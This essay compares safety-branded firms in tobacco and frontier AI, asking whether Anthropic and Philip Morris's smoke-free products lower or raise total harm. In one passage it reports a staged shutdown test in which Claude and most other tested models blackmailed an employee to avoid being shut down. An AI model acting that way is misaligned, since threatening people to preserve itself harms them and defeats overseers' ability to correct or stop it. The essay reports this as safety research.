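# Does a safety-branded competitor slow or speed a dangerous industry? Evidence from tobacco and frontier AI

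## The question and the two industries

In November 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned on the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI firms could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not say so. Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook* reports that he concluded AI companies should acknowledge the hazards of their systems as openly as the benefits. In a September 2026 interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said more bluntly that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

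Amodei used tobacco as a warning about staying silent on a product's dangers. Cigarette makers also sold products as safer: first filters, then "light" brands, and in this century devices that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI while building and selling some of the most capable AI in the world. Such a firm is a safety-branded entrant, meaning that it enters a dangerous industry, or repositions itself within one, and presents itself as the safer choice. The question is how such a firm changes the industry around it, and whether the total harm ends up lower or higher than it would have been without the firm. Anthropic says its practices push rivals to match them, which it calls a race to the top. Its critics say it has added another strong competitor to a race that was already too fast.

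Much of the public argument is about whether Anthropic is sincere, not how it affects the industry. Some critics call its warnings "safety theater," a charge that Amodei denied on *60 Minutes*, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Others suspect the warnings are a sales pitch, since software capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of office work. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence about motive, but it leaves the effect open, because a sincere firm can still make its industry more dangerous. A tobacco company with cynical motives can also save lives if enough smokers switch to its less harmful products.

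### Cigarettes and what companies sell in their place

Cigarettes kill mainly because they burn. The tip of a cigarette reaches 800 to 900°C during a puff, and at that heat tobacco leaf breaks down into thousands of chemicals, dozens of which cause cancer. The particles in the smoke, which settle as tar, carry many of these chemicals deep into the lungs. Carbon monoxide replaces oxygen in the blood and, together with other gases and fine particles, strains the heart and arteries. Over decades, exposure to this smoke causes lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease.

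Nicotine keeps people smoking because it is highly addictive and reaches the brain within seconds of a puff. A smoker therefore inhales smoke many times a day for years. Nicotine raises heart rate and blood pressure and poses particular risks in pregnancy and adolescence, but it accounts for little of the cancer and lung disease that smoking causes. In principle, a company could sell people nicotine and leave out most of what kills them. The products that companies have offered as safer differ a good deal in how far they are designed to do this.

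| Product | What it is | Tobacco leaf? | Burning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter cigarette | An ordinary cigarette with a plug of fiber at the mouth end, which traps some of the particles in the smoke | Yes | Yes |
| Snus | Moist ground tobacco, loose or in a small pouch, that the user holds under the upper lip; long popular in Sweden | Yes | No |
| Nicotine pouch | A pouch for the lip, like snus, but with nicotine and plant fiber in place of tobacco | No | No |
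| E-cigarette | A battery-powered device that heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol for inhaling | No | No |
| Heated tobacco product | A device, such as IQOS, that heats tobacco to make an inhalable aerosol, at temperatures well below those of a lit cigarette | Yes | Not as a cigarette does |

The filter is the odd one out. It leaves the fire in place and tries to clean up the smoke. The other products do away with the fire, which gives them a much better starting point, though not a guarantee. An aerosol can carry toxic substances of its own, and oral tobacco contains carcinogens even when nobody lights it. The industry's name for the newer products, "reduced-risk products," therefore assumes something that researchers have to show for each one. On heated tobacco the dispute is live. The clinical evidence on its safety is inadequate and at risk of bias, according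 to research by a group at the University of Bath that Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International* cites. (The site is a declared opponent of the industry, and it documents company tactics for a living.)

How people use a product matters as much as what is in it. A smoker may switch entirely to e-cigarettes, or may become a dual user who vapes at work but smokes at home, and so still inhales smoke every day. A teenager who vapes but would otherwise have used nothing takes on a new risk, however small.

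Two kinds of company sell these products. Philip Morris International (PMI) is one kind, a cigarette maker that rebranded. It became a separate public company in 2008, when it split from Altria, which kept the American cigarette business. PMI has about 23% of the cigarette market outside China, by Tobacco Tactics' figures, and its brands include Marlboro, the best-selling cigarette in the international market. It now describes its goal as a "smoke-free future" in which it will eventually stop selling cigarettes, and IQOS is central to that plan. PMI also sells snus and nicotine pouches. It bought the Danish manufacturer AG Snus in 2021 and, after a $16 billion offer, Swedish Match in 2022. It also paid Altria $2.7 billion for the right to sell IQOS in the United States. Even so, about 59% of PMI's revenue in 2025 came from cigarettes and other smoked tobacco.

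Juul came from outside the tobacco industry. Its founders were two Stanford design graduates with no cigarette brand to protect, and the e-cigarette they launched in 2015 competed directly with cigarettes.

The two kinds of company have different incentives. When a Marlboro smoker switches to IQOS, PMI gains one sale and loses another, so it does best if IQOS attracts other companies' smokers, or people who would otherwise quit, while PMI's own cigarettes keep selling. A start-up has no cigarette sales to lose, but it earns as much from a customer who never smoked as from one who did, and its accounts don't distinguish between them. A cigarette company can also own part of a start-up, as Altria did when it bought 35% of Juul in December 2018.

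### Frontier AI and the founding of Anthropic

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training means running an enormous amount of data through a program on specialized chips and automatically adjusting the program until it performs well. This is so expensive that there are few frontier labs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, early in 2025, Amodei said that until recently only three, four or perhaps five companies, all American, could produce frontier models. The arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just changed that.

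Rogelberg reports that Amodei sorts the risks of these models by how soon they arrive: bias and misinformation already, then harmful information that draws on advanced science and engineering, and finally systems so autonomous that they lock humans out of decisions. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei also said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

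He fears that AI could let far more people build biological weapons. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills now, he told the Council on Foreign Relations. A model that could talk an unskilled person through the work would raise that number to tens of millions, unless its maker stopped it from helping. Blocking that help is difficult because the same knowledge has good uses. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines too.

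Some misuse has already happened. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding assistant to attack around 30 organizations and had broken into a few, according to Madhyamam.

Loss of control is harder to picture, and so far much of the evidence comes from staged tests. CBS News describes one in which Anthropic's researchers gave its model, Claude, control of an email account at a made-up company. The emails revealed that the company was about to shut the model down, and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair. Almost all the popular models from other companies that Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic says it then made changes and Claude no longer does this in the test. The results show that the problem was common across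 the industry, but not how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the situation to leave the model few options.

Nobody can count deaths from the worst of these outcomes as epidemiologists count deaths from smoking, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. These estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event and should carry less weight than a mortality table, but they make it hard to dismiss the fear as one company's invention.

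Anthropic grew out of a disagreement inside OpenAI. Amodei was a research leader there in 2019 and 2020 and worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He and several colleagues had come to believe the scaling hypothesis, which holds that relatively simple programs get better at all kinds of mental tasks as developers give them more data and computing power. The group had measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and it predicted that the trend would hold at a billion dollars and beyond. They also believed that scaling was not enough and that developers would need alignment, the work of making a system reliably do what people intend.

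Amodei says OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the first idea but did not take the second seriously enough. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and six other former employees, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This account of the split comes from one side, and Amodei declined to give the Council on Foreign Relations his detailed reasons.

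He pointed out that OpenAI had itself begun by claiming it would build the technology in the right way. OpenAI was therefore a safety-branded entrant too, and Anthropic's founders started their company because they were disappointed with it.

Amodei calls the years since then almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. It is a poor experiment because the two companies compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so each changes what the other does. Comparing them can show which behaved better, but not how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, which is the counterfactual needed to judge Anthropic's effect.

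As of December 2026, Anthropic is one of the leading frontier labs. It listed its stock in November, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) calls it a $1 trillion public company. It is also losing allies in the movement that helped create it. On the eve of the listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

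### Pace, harm per unit and total harm

In both industries, arguments about safety-branded entrants tend to conflate three outcomes that can move in different directions. Pace is how fast the industry grows or its product improves. In tobacco that means growth in sales and users, and in AI it mostly means how quickly models become more capable. Harm per unit of activity is the damage from a given amount of use, such as a year of smoking or a million conversations with a chatbot. Total harm is all the damage the industry does to people.

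In the simplest case, total harm is the amount of activity multiplied by the harm per unit, so an industry can grow while total harm falls if the harm per unit falls enough. Suppose there are 100 smokers and each one's habit has a harm score of 1, for a total of 100. An entrant then sells a product that is one fifth as harmful. Thirty smokers switch to it completely, and 50 people who would never have used nicotine take it up. The industry has grown by half, to 150 customers, but total harm has fallen to 86: 70 from the remaining smokers, 6 from those who switched and 10 from the new users.

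Suppose instead that only 5 smokers switch, with the same 50 newcomers. The industry again has 150 customers, and the average customer is again much safer, but total harm rises to 106. With these numbers, each complete switch reduces harm by 0.8 and each newcomer adds 0.2, so four newcomers cancel one switch. Market growth and product safety are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is real.

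Conversely, a company that wins tight restrictions on e-cigarettes may reduce the number of people using nicotine but still raise total harm, if enough people who quit vaping go back to smoking.

In AI, how much a slower pace reduces harm depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei argued for slowing down in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Suppose the chance of disaster when models reach that level is 10%. If a lab brings the date forward by a year, but its safety methods spread through the industry and cut the chance to 6%, it has sped the industry up and made it safer. Delaying the date by a year would leave the risk at 10% if everyone spent the time on better products.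 Real percentages of this kind are not available, so people who agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct can still disagree about its effect.

Averages are also less useful in AI than in tobacco. Smoking deaths accumulate one smoker at a time, and a product that is safer per user does a predictable amount of good for each person who switches to it. A single AI model that helped someone start a pandemic could do more damage than all the others combined, and the lab with the best record per conversation could still be the one that releases it.

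## The case that a safety-branded entrant makes the industry safer

Supporters of Anthropic and supporters of PMI's smoke-free products make a similar argument. They say people will build powerful AI, or keep wanting nicotine, whatever any one company decides, so some companies will lead the market. In their view, a careful leader does less harm than the careless one it displaces, and it can push the others to be more careful too. The argument depends on different steps in the two industries.

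### Powerful AI is coming anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what safeguards developers put on a model, how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. If he is right, it matters a great deal who the developers are.

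*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, calls the company's decision to develop AI a "calculated bet." Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that too many of the people racing to build AI don't want to slow down at all. (He is married to Anthropic's president, and said he isn't a neutral party.) Some don't believe in the risks, he thinks, and others may not mind them. He therefore disagrees with critics, who often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to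 go slowly together but each goes fast for fear of the others. In that situation, a company that joins the race is part of the problem. Karnofsky expects that even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome that slowdown, but he thinks losing these people's influence on safety would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

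His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this was less true around 2021. There were only a few serious labs then, and their leaders were all fairly worried, so restraint by one might have encouraged restraint by the others. Karnofsky partly agreed, but said a delay then would have been worth less because researchers had little useful to do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

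That reply is reasonable, but Anthropic's founders made their decision in 2021. Today's crowded field is weaker evidence for that decision, particularly if Anthropic's own success drew in some of the newcomers.

### Why the careful lab has to be at the front

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a company worried about AI can't just study small models and leave the large ones to others. The company's reasons are that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, among them Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough either, because researchers need to examine the model's internals and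 retrain it.

Anthropic also wants to be able to warn people. It describes a range of possible worlds. In the most hopeful, existing safety methods are already nearly sufficient, and in the middle of the range a large scientific effort can prevent catastrophe. In the worst, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop the technology's development, even though this would mean arguing against its own product. Karnofsky was unsure how people would respond to such a warning. If Anthropic announced that it was stopping because its AI was unsafe, governments might finally act, or everyone might laugh at the "doomers" and carry on.

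Anthropic saw from the start that safety research at the frontier could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it to the public until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Its strategy is now much more commercial. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the mission because it allows Anthropic to do frontier research and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

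### How one lab could change the others

Andy Matuschak found a gap in the 2023 document. In *Anthropic*, his notes on it, he asks why other labs would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

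A safety practice spreads most simply when Anthropic publishes a method and other companies copy it, which they are more likely to do if it is cheap. Karnofsky and Wiblin call the cost of being careful the "safety tax," and Karnofsky compares lowering it to the history of solar power, which heavy research spending eventually made competitive with coal. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks," the tricks that get a model to give help its maker has forbidden. Getting the filters to work took much effort, and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily takes more.

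A method can also spread for reasons that have little to do with safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is now common across the industry. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation that simply made AI more useful. If they are right, its popularity is weak evidence that the market rewards caution.

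Amodei describes the recruitment channel most concretely. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

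This is plausible because labs compete hard for researchers, but it is Amodei's own recollection, and he names no company or practice. Candidates can also reward only the safety measures they can see, which might include a published policy but not a lab's private decision against running a dangerous experiment. Karnofsky adds that many of Anthropic's best people came because they wanted to work on safety, so the talent it attracts partly offsets the safety tax.

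Amodei says customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure, though he gives no example. Karnofsky thinks companies have an advantage over nonprofits in shaping policy. Nonprofits seem more neutral, but politicians often want to know how a rule would affect business, and a leading company can tell them. A lab can also try out a practice that regulators might later require of everyone, and publish what it learns about its models' dangers.

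Amodei admits that there is a "real tension" in the race to the top. A company can pull its rivals up more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says a company can still exert some pull from behind. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The slowdown he now argues for, which he calls pacing, would apply to the whole industry.

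For AI, the most important premise is that Anthropic changes how its rivals behave. By Karnofsky's account, they will race whatever Anthropic does, and one careful lab can't prevent a disaster at another. Suppose there are five labs, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 9.6%. If a more careful sixth lab with a 1% risk enters and changes nothing else, the combined risk rises to about 10.5%, even though the average lab is now safer. If it replaces one of the five instead, the risk falls to about 8.7%. If nobody leaves, the newcomer has to get each of the others down from 2% to about 1.8% to bring the combined risk back to 9.6%.

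The numbers are invented, but they support Anthropic's case in one respect, because a modest influence on several rivals can outweigh the risk that a careful lab adds. If the lab also speeds up the race, which the numbers leave out, its influence would have to be greater. For the premise to hold, rivals must copy practices that prevent disasters, not only those that appeal to recruits, and the benefit must exceed the harm from the lost time. Anthropic must also have enough resources left over to keep developing such practices. When Wiblin suggested that competition might soon force the company to spend nearly everything on keeping up, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility."

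### A supporter with serious doubts

Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI, before leaving in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he concludes that the company is probably good for the world. He thinks frontier labs can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying the most capable models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expects this to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, and he feels worse about the current industry when he imagines it without the company.

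He doesn't fully trust that comparison. He notes that making it properly means imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be making other labs safer, or working for governments and nonprofits, and he worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He says he is less sure than he would like that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on it.

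He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He believes that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of these companies to try.

Carlsmith thinks the benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines, don't justify building it now. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own today, because some competitors seem determined to continue regardless. But he can imagine a time when it should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

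### The case for harm reduction in tobacco

Harm reduction means making a risky habit less dangerous for people who will continue it. In tobacco, the argument starts with smokers who don't quit. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a 2006 review, makes the case for "inveterate" smokers, noting that 45 million Americans still smoked after 40 years of increasingly forceful campaigns. Fagerstrom, Mravcik and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of global tobacco control*, make a similar case for the whole world, citing a projection that the number of smokers will fall only from 1.4 billion in 2022 to 1.24 billion in 2050. The European Union wants tobacco use below 5% by 2040, but on current trends about 19% of its people will still smoke in 2050.

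None of these five authors lists a tobacco company as an employer, although Fagerstrom works through a consulting firm. They agree that taxes, advertising bans and help with quitting have reduced smoking, and object only that the decline is too slow. *Closing the Harm Reduction Gap*, a 2026 editorial, cites Türkiye, which has a perfect score on the World Health Organization's scale of tobacco-control measures, yet 31.1% of its people smoke. This example is weaker than it looks, because Brazil has the same score and a smoking rate of 11.9%, and the scale measures how strong a country's policies are, not how well it enforces them.

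The next step in the argument is that most of the harm comes from smoke. *A Risk Assessment Matrix for Public Health Principles* (2017) even says that nicotine doesn't promote heart disease, but the argument requires only a product much less harmful than a cigarette. Fagerstrom and colleagues accept that the long-term effects of the newer products are still under study, and recommend that doctors tell patients that giving up nicotine altogether is ideal.

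Large companies matter to this argument because a product has to reach smokers before it can help them. Fagerstrom and colleagues describe a study in England in which heated tobacco had the largest estimated effect on whether people quit smoking, but e-cigarettes did the most good overall because far more people used them.

PMI can reach many smokers. *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?*, a qualified defense of the company by the journalist Gunther, reports that it sells Marlboro in about 170 countries and smoke-free products in more than 100 markets. Nearly all of its investment and research spending goes into smoke-free products, and cigarette profits pay for it. PMI says that 43 million people use these products and that 70% of them have given up cigarettes. In Gunther's account, its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, gives no date for the promised end of cigarette sales.

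The medical journal *The Lancet* has told PMI to stop making cigarettes immediately. Gunther replies that selling the cigarette business would do no good, because the buyer would go on making Marlboros. This is the tobacco version of Karnofsky's argument about leaving the AI race. It doesn't quite answer *The Lancet*, since PMI could close its factories instead of selling them. Gunther says the company's duty to its shareholders rules that out. A better reply might be that Marlboro smokers would buy another brand.

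Public-health supporters can make their case without trusting PMI. Olczak wants governments to tax smoke-free products less than cigarettes. Fagerstrom and colleagues also oppose taxing the two as if they were equally dangerous, but they judge the policy by how many people stop smoking. *A science-based product regulation* (2025) proposes that regulators set limits on toxic emissions and tighten them over time. These limits would apply to every seller, regardless of what it had promised.

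In tobacco, the argument depends mainly on who buys the new product and what they do next. PMI could save lives without changing its rivals' behavior if its customers would otherwise have kept smoking and now stop. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that these conditions hold. In most of its submissions, the industry claimed to target only current or former smokers, but more than 8% of regular e-cigarette users had never smoked, and the industry regularly promoted dual use in its submissions.

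The 8% figure is less damaging than it sounds, because at the earlier example's rate of four newcomers to one switch, eight newcomers in every hundred users cancel the benefit of only two complete switches. Dual use is a bigger threat to the argument, because a customer who vapes and still smokes as much as before has gained nothing. So are customers who would have quit nicotine altogether without the new product. They look like successful switchers in a company's figures, but the product has left them worse off than quitting would have.

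## The case that it makes things worse, and the view that the law decides

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, where he first trained models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still describes the company's leaders and staff as altruistic. But he worries that their altruism makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead, because people who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead.

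This criticism applies to a sincere company even more than to a cynical one. Critics add that Anthropic speeds up the race, absorbs people and money that could have gone into slowing it, and reassures a public that should be alarmed.

### One more competitor

In 2025, some critics on online AI safety forums called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists," people who sped AI up while giving safety as their reason. Their case starts at OpenAI. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, the measurements behind the scaling hypothesis. Critics say that publishing it showed every other lab where to invest. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot and some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.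 He planned to build the model fast, gain a lead and hold back the release, but GPT-3 soon went on sale, apparently against his wishes.

Critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The usual defense is that someone else would have built one. The critics reply that Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to invest heavily, even after GPT-3. Google hurried only after ChatGPT came out.

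Some at OpenAI had also argued that building powerful AI early, while chips were scarce, would make progress smoother than building it later on a large stock of unused computing power. Critics answer that any company in a hurry could make the same argument, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later sought money from the United Arab Emirates to make more chips.

The Google episode is good evidence against the claim that large language models would have arrived on the same schedule anyway. It involved OpenAI, which also began with a promise of safety, so it counts against safety-branded entrants in general. But it happened before Anthropic existed, so it can't show what a second such entrant added after 2021. For that period, Zarkesh says Anthropic has pushed the frontier forward itself and has helped Chinese developers through distillation, in which one company trains a model on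 the outputs of another's. He also thinks it has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, accepts that people who fear AI can fairly be criticized for investing in it. He doubts that his money made much difference, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He says that if he had declined, Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps on better terms, and it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better for it. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, which gives him more to spend if AI advances quickly and the need is greatest. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, turned down the chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or have a financial reason to think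 well of them. Tallinn agreed that concern about sending that signal had made him hesitate.

Tallinn's reply is a better defense of his investment than of the founders' decision to start Anthropic. If they could have raised the money anywhere, his refusal to invest would have changed little, but their decision mattered a great deal.

Other defenders, for much the same reasons as Karnofsky, said the critics overvalue delay. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called the critique one-sided and wrong on many facts, and said he would have quit years earlier if he had believed it. He didn't have time to answer it in detail, and some of his reasons rested on information that wasn't public.

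Much of this disagreement depends on whether safety research can succeed. Proponents of the "moderate accelerationist" critique give Anthropic's technical work almost no weight because they don't believe anyone can keep a fully general AI under control. They therefore see even a small speed-up as harm with no benefit. Someone who thinks a leading lab can make the technology much safer could accept the same speed-up in exchange for that safety.

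### People, money and reassurance

Anthropic drew early funding and many recruits from people who feared AI. Critics say that its founders, like OpenAI's, voiced their fears, attracted engineers and donors who shared them, and then came to depend on large technology companies for computing power and billions of dollars. An engineer who joined for the sake of safety may end up improving the product. Zarkesh's career fits this description, though one career is weak evidence about a whole company. He also credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A lab without people who cared about safety would probably have found those changes harder to make.

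Critics with opposing concerns make the complaint about reassurance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of an independent research group, says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks it has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary failures of today's chatbots. The Center for AI Safety objects to the same brand because the Center takes those catastrophes seriously.

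The forum critics would almost have preferred an openly reckless company in the lead, because everyone's position would then have been clear. With trusted people in charge, they say, the safety community couldn't decide whether to support the work or fight it. Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models also made it seem that safety would catch up.

There is also evidence against the claim that a safety brand calms people. Zarkesh says Anthropic has done an enormous amount to make people aware of AI's risks. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. A warning from inside a leading lab might create more pressure for a halt than the same warning from a campaigner. To show that the brand does harm, critics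 would need evidence that the public or governments would have acted sooner without it.

### What the lead is for

By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually decided that pushing toward recursive self-improvement was desirable. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic also narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's view of other labs is biased, because it justifies its speed partly by its distrust of them and would find that speed harder to defend if it thought better of OpenAI.

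Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to guard against this kind of drift. Its trustees are charged with protecting humanity's long-term interests and can choose a majority of the board. Critics complained in 2025 that the trust had picked directors known for building large businesses, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix. They suspected that Anthropic's leaders had about as much say over these appointments as the trustees did. The employee who defended the company said that press coverage had got much about the trust wrong, and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person.

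Investors are another source of pressure. In a leaked memo about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that investors who may put in more later gain some "soft power" over a company. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing if investors asked for them.

The case for keeping a lead depends on how the company will use it. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view he labels "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. If none comes, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival allows. They would use their very advanced models for alignment research during that time and release the result at the last possible moment. He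 thinks a careful company that quits now gives up this fallback and does little or nothing to raise the chance of a global pause.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as the openly nationalist version of the race. In both, those who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to reach dangerous AI first. Buterin admires Alexander and accepts that he means well. But every competitor can use the same reasoning to justify accelerating, and each one that does shortens the others' leads.

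The length of the lead matters a great deal. Alexander's examples give the careful companies a lead of two or six months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, but says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If CA23 is right about the lead, years of acceleration would yield a few weeks of research.

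A company also has options between racing and shutting down. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab announce a halt to training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others don't follow. This would test Karnofsky's belief that rivals will race regardless, and the lab would give up much less than if it quit for good. It would still be difficult, because the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving says companies rarely act on such evidence.

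Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology on the grounds that you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks great if its current methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't.

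### The parallel case against tobacco companies

Many tobacco-control researchers also think the safer product protects the dangerous business, but they are describing an industry in decline. Bialous and Glantz (2018), in *Heated tobacco products*, note that adult smoking fell from 24% in 2007 to 21% in 2015 and that governments were adopting stronger controls, which would cut into the companies' profits if it continued. Heated tobacco keeps customers buying from the same companies and gives them a health argument for exemptions from taxes and advertising rules. Bialous and Glantz also fear that visible use of the devices will make tobacco in general more acceptable again.

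Tobacco companies had been developing alternatives to cigarettes since the 1960s, but the early heated products sold badly. Bialous and Glantz suggest that legal fears also held the companies back, since calling a new product safer would have meant admitting that cigarettes were dangerous. Independent companies began selling e-cigarettes around 2007, and the growing popularity of e-cigarettes may have pushed the cigarette makers to try again. So outside competition may have changed what the incumbents sold, as supporters of safety-branded entrants would predict, but it didn't make them stop selling cigarettes.

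PMI's internal plans support part of the accusation. In a 2014 document, PMI planned to establish tobacco companies as a legitimate part of the debate on regulating reduced-risk products. The document is good evidence of what PMI wanted, but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

Smoking figures can support either side. Bialous and Glantz see policies that work and an industry trying to undermine them. Fagerstrom and colleagues look at the same kind of decline and consider it too slow. They compare the new products with different ideas of what would happen without them. If strict controls would soon have ended most smoking anyway, a product that weakens those controls could do great harm. If not, the benefit to smokers who switch matters more.

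Bialous and Glantz conclude that governments should refuse all harm-reduction partnerships with tobacco companies. That may be wise given the industry's history, but it is a judgment about the companies and doesn't settle how their products affect smokers.

### A floor under the whole industry

Other writers think the law largely determines which of these effects is stronger. Steven Adler formerly led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, according to his Lawfare profile. In April 2025 he warned in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, against relying on a "race to the top" and called for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor."

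Adler accepts that competition improves safety in some ways. When customers complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and a fix at one company puts pressure on the others. But this pressure doesn't ensure that every company acts safely. A company can ignore it or respond late, as Meta did when it published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. As far as Adler knows, Anthropic never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

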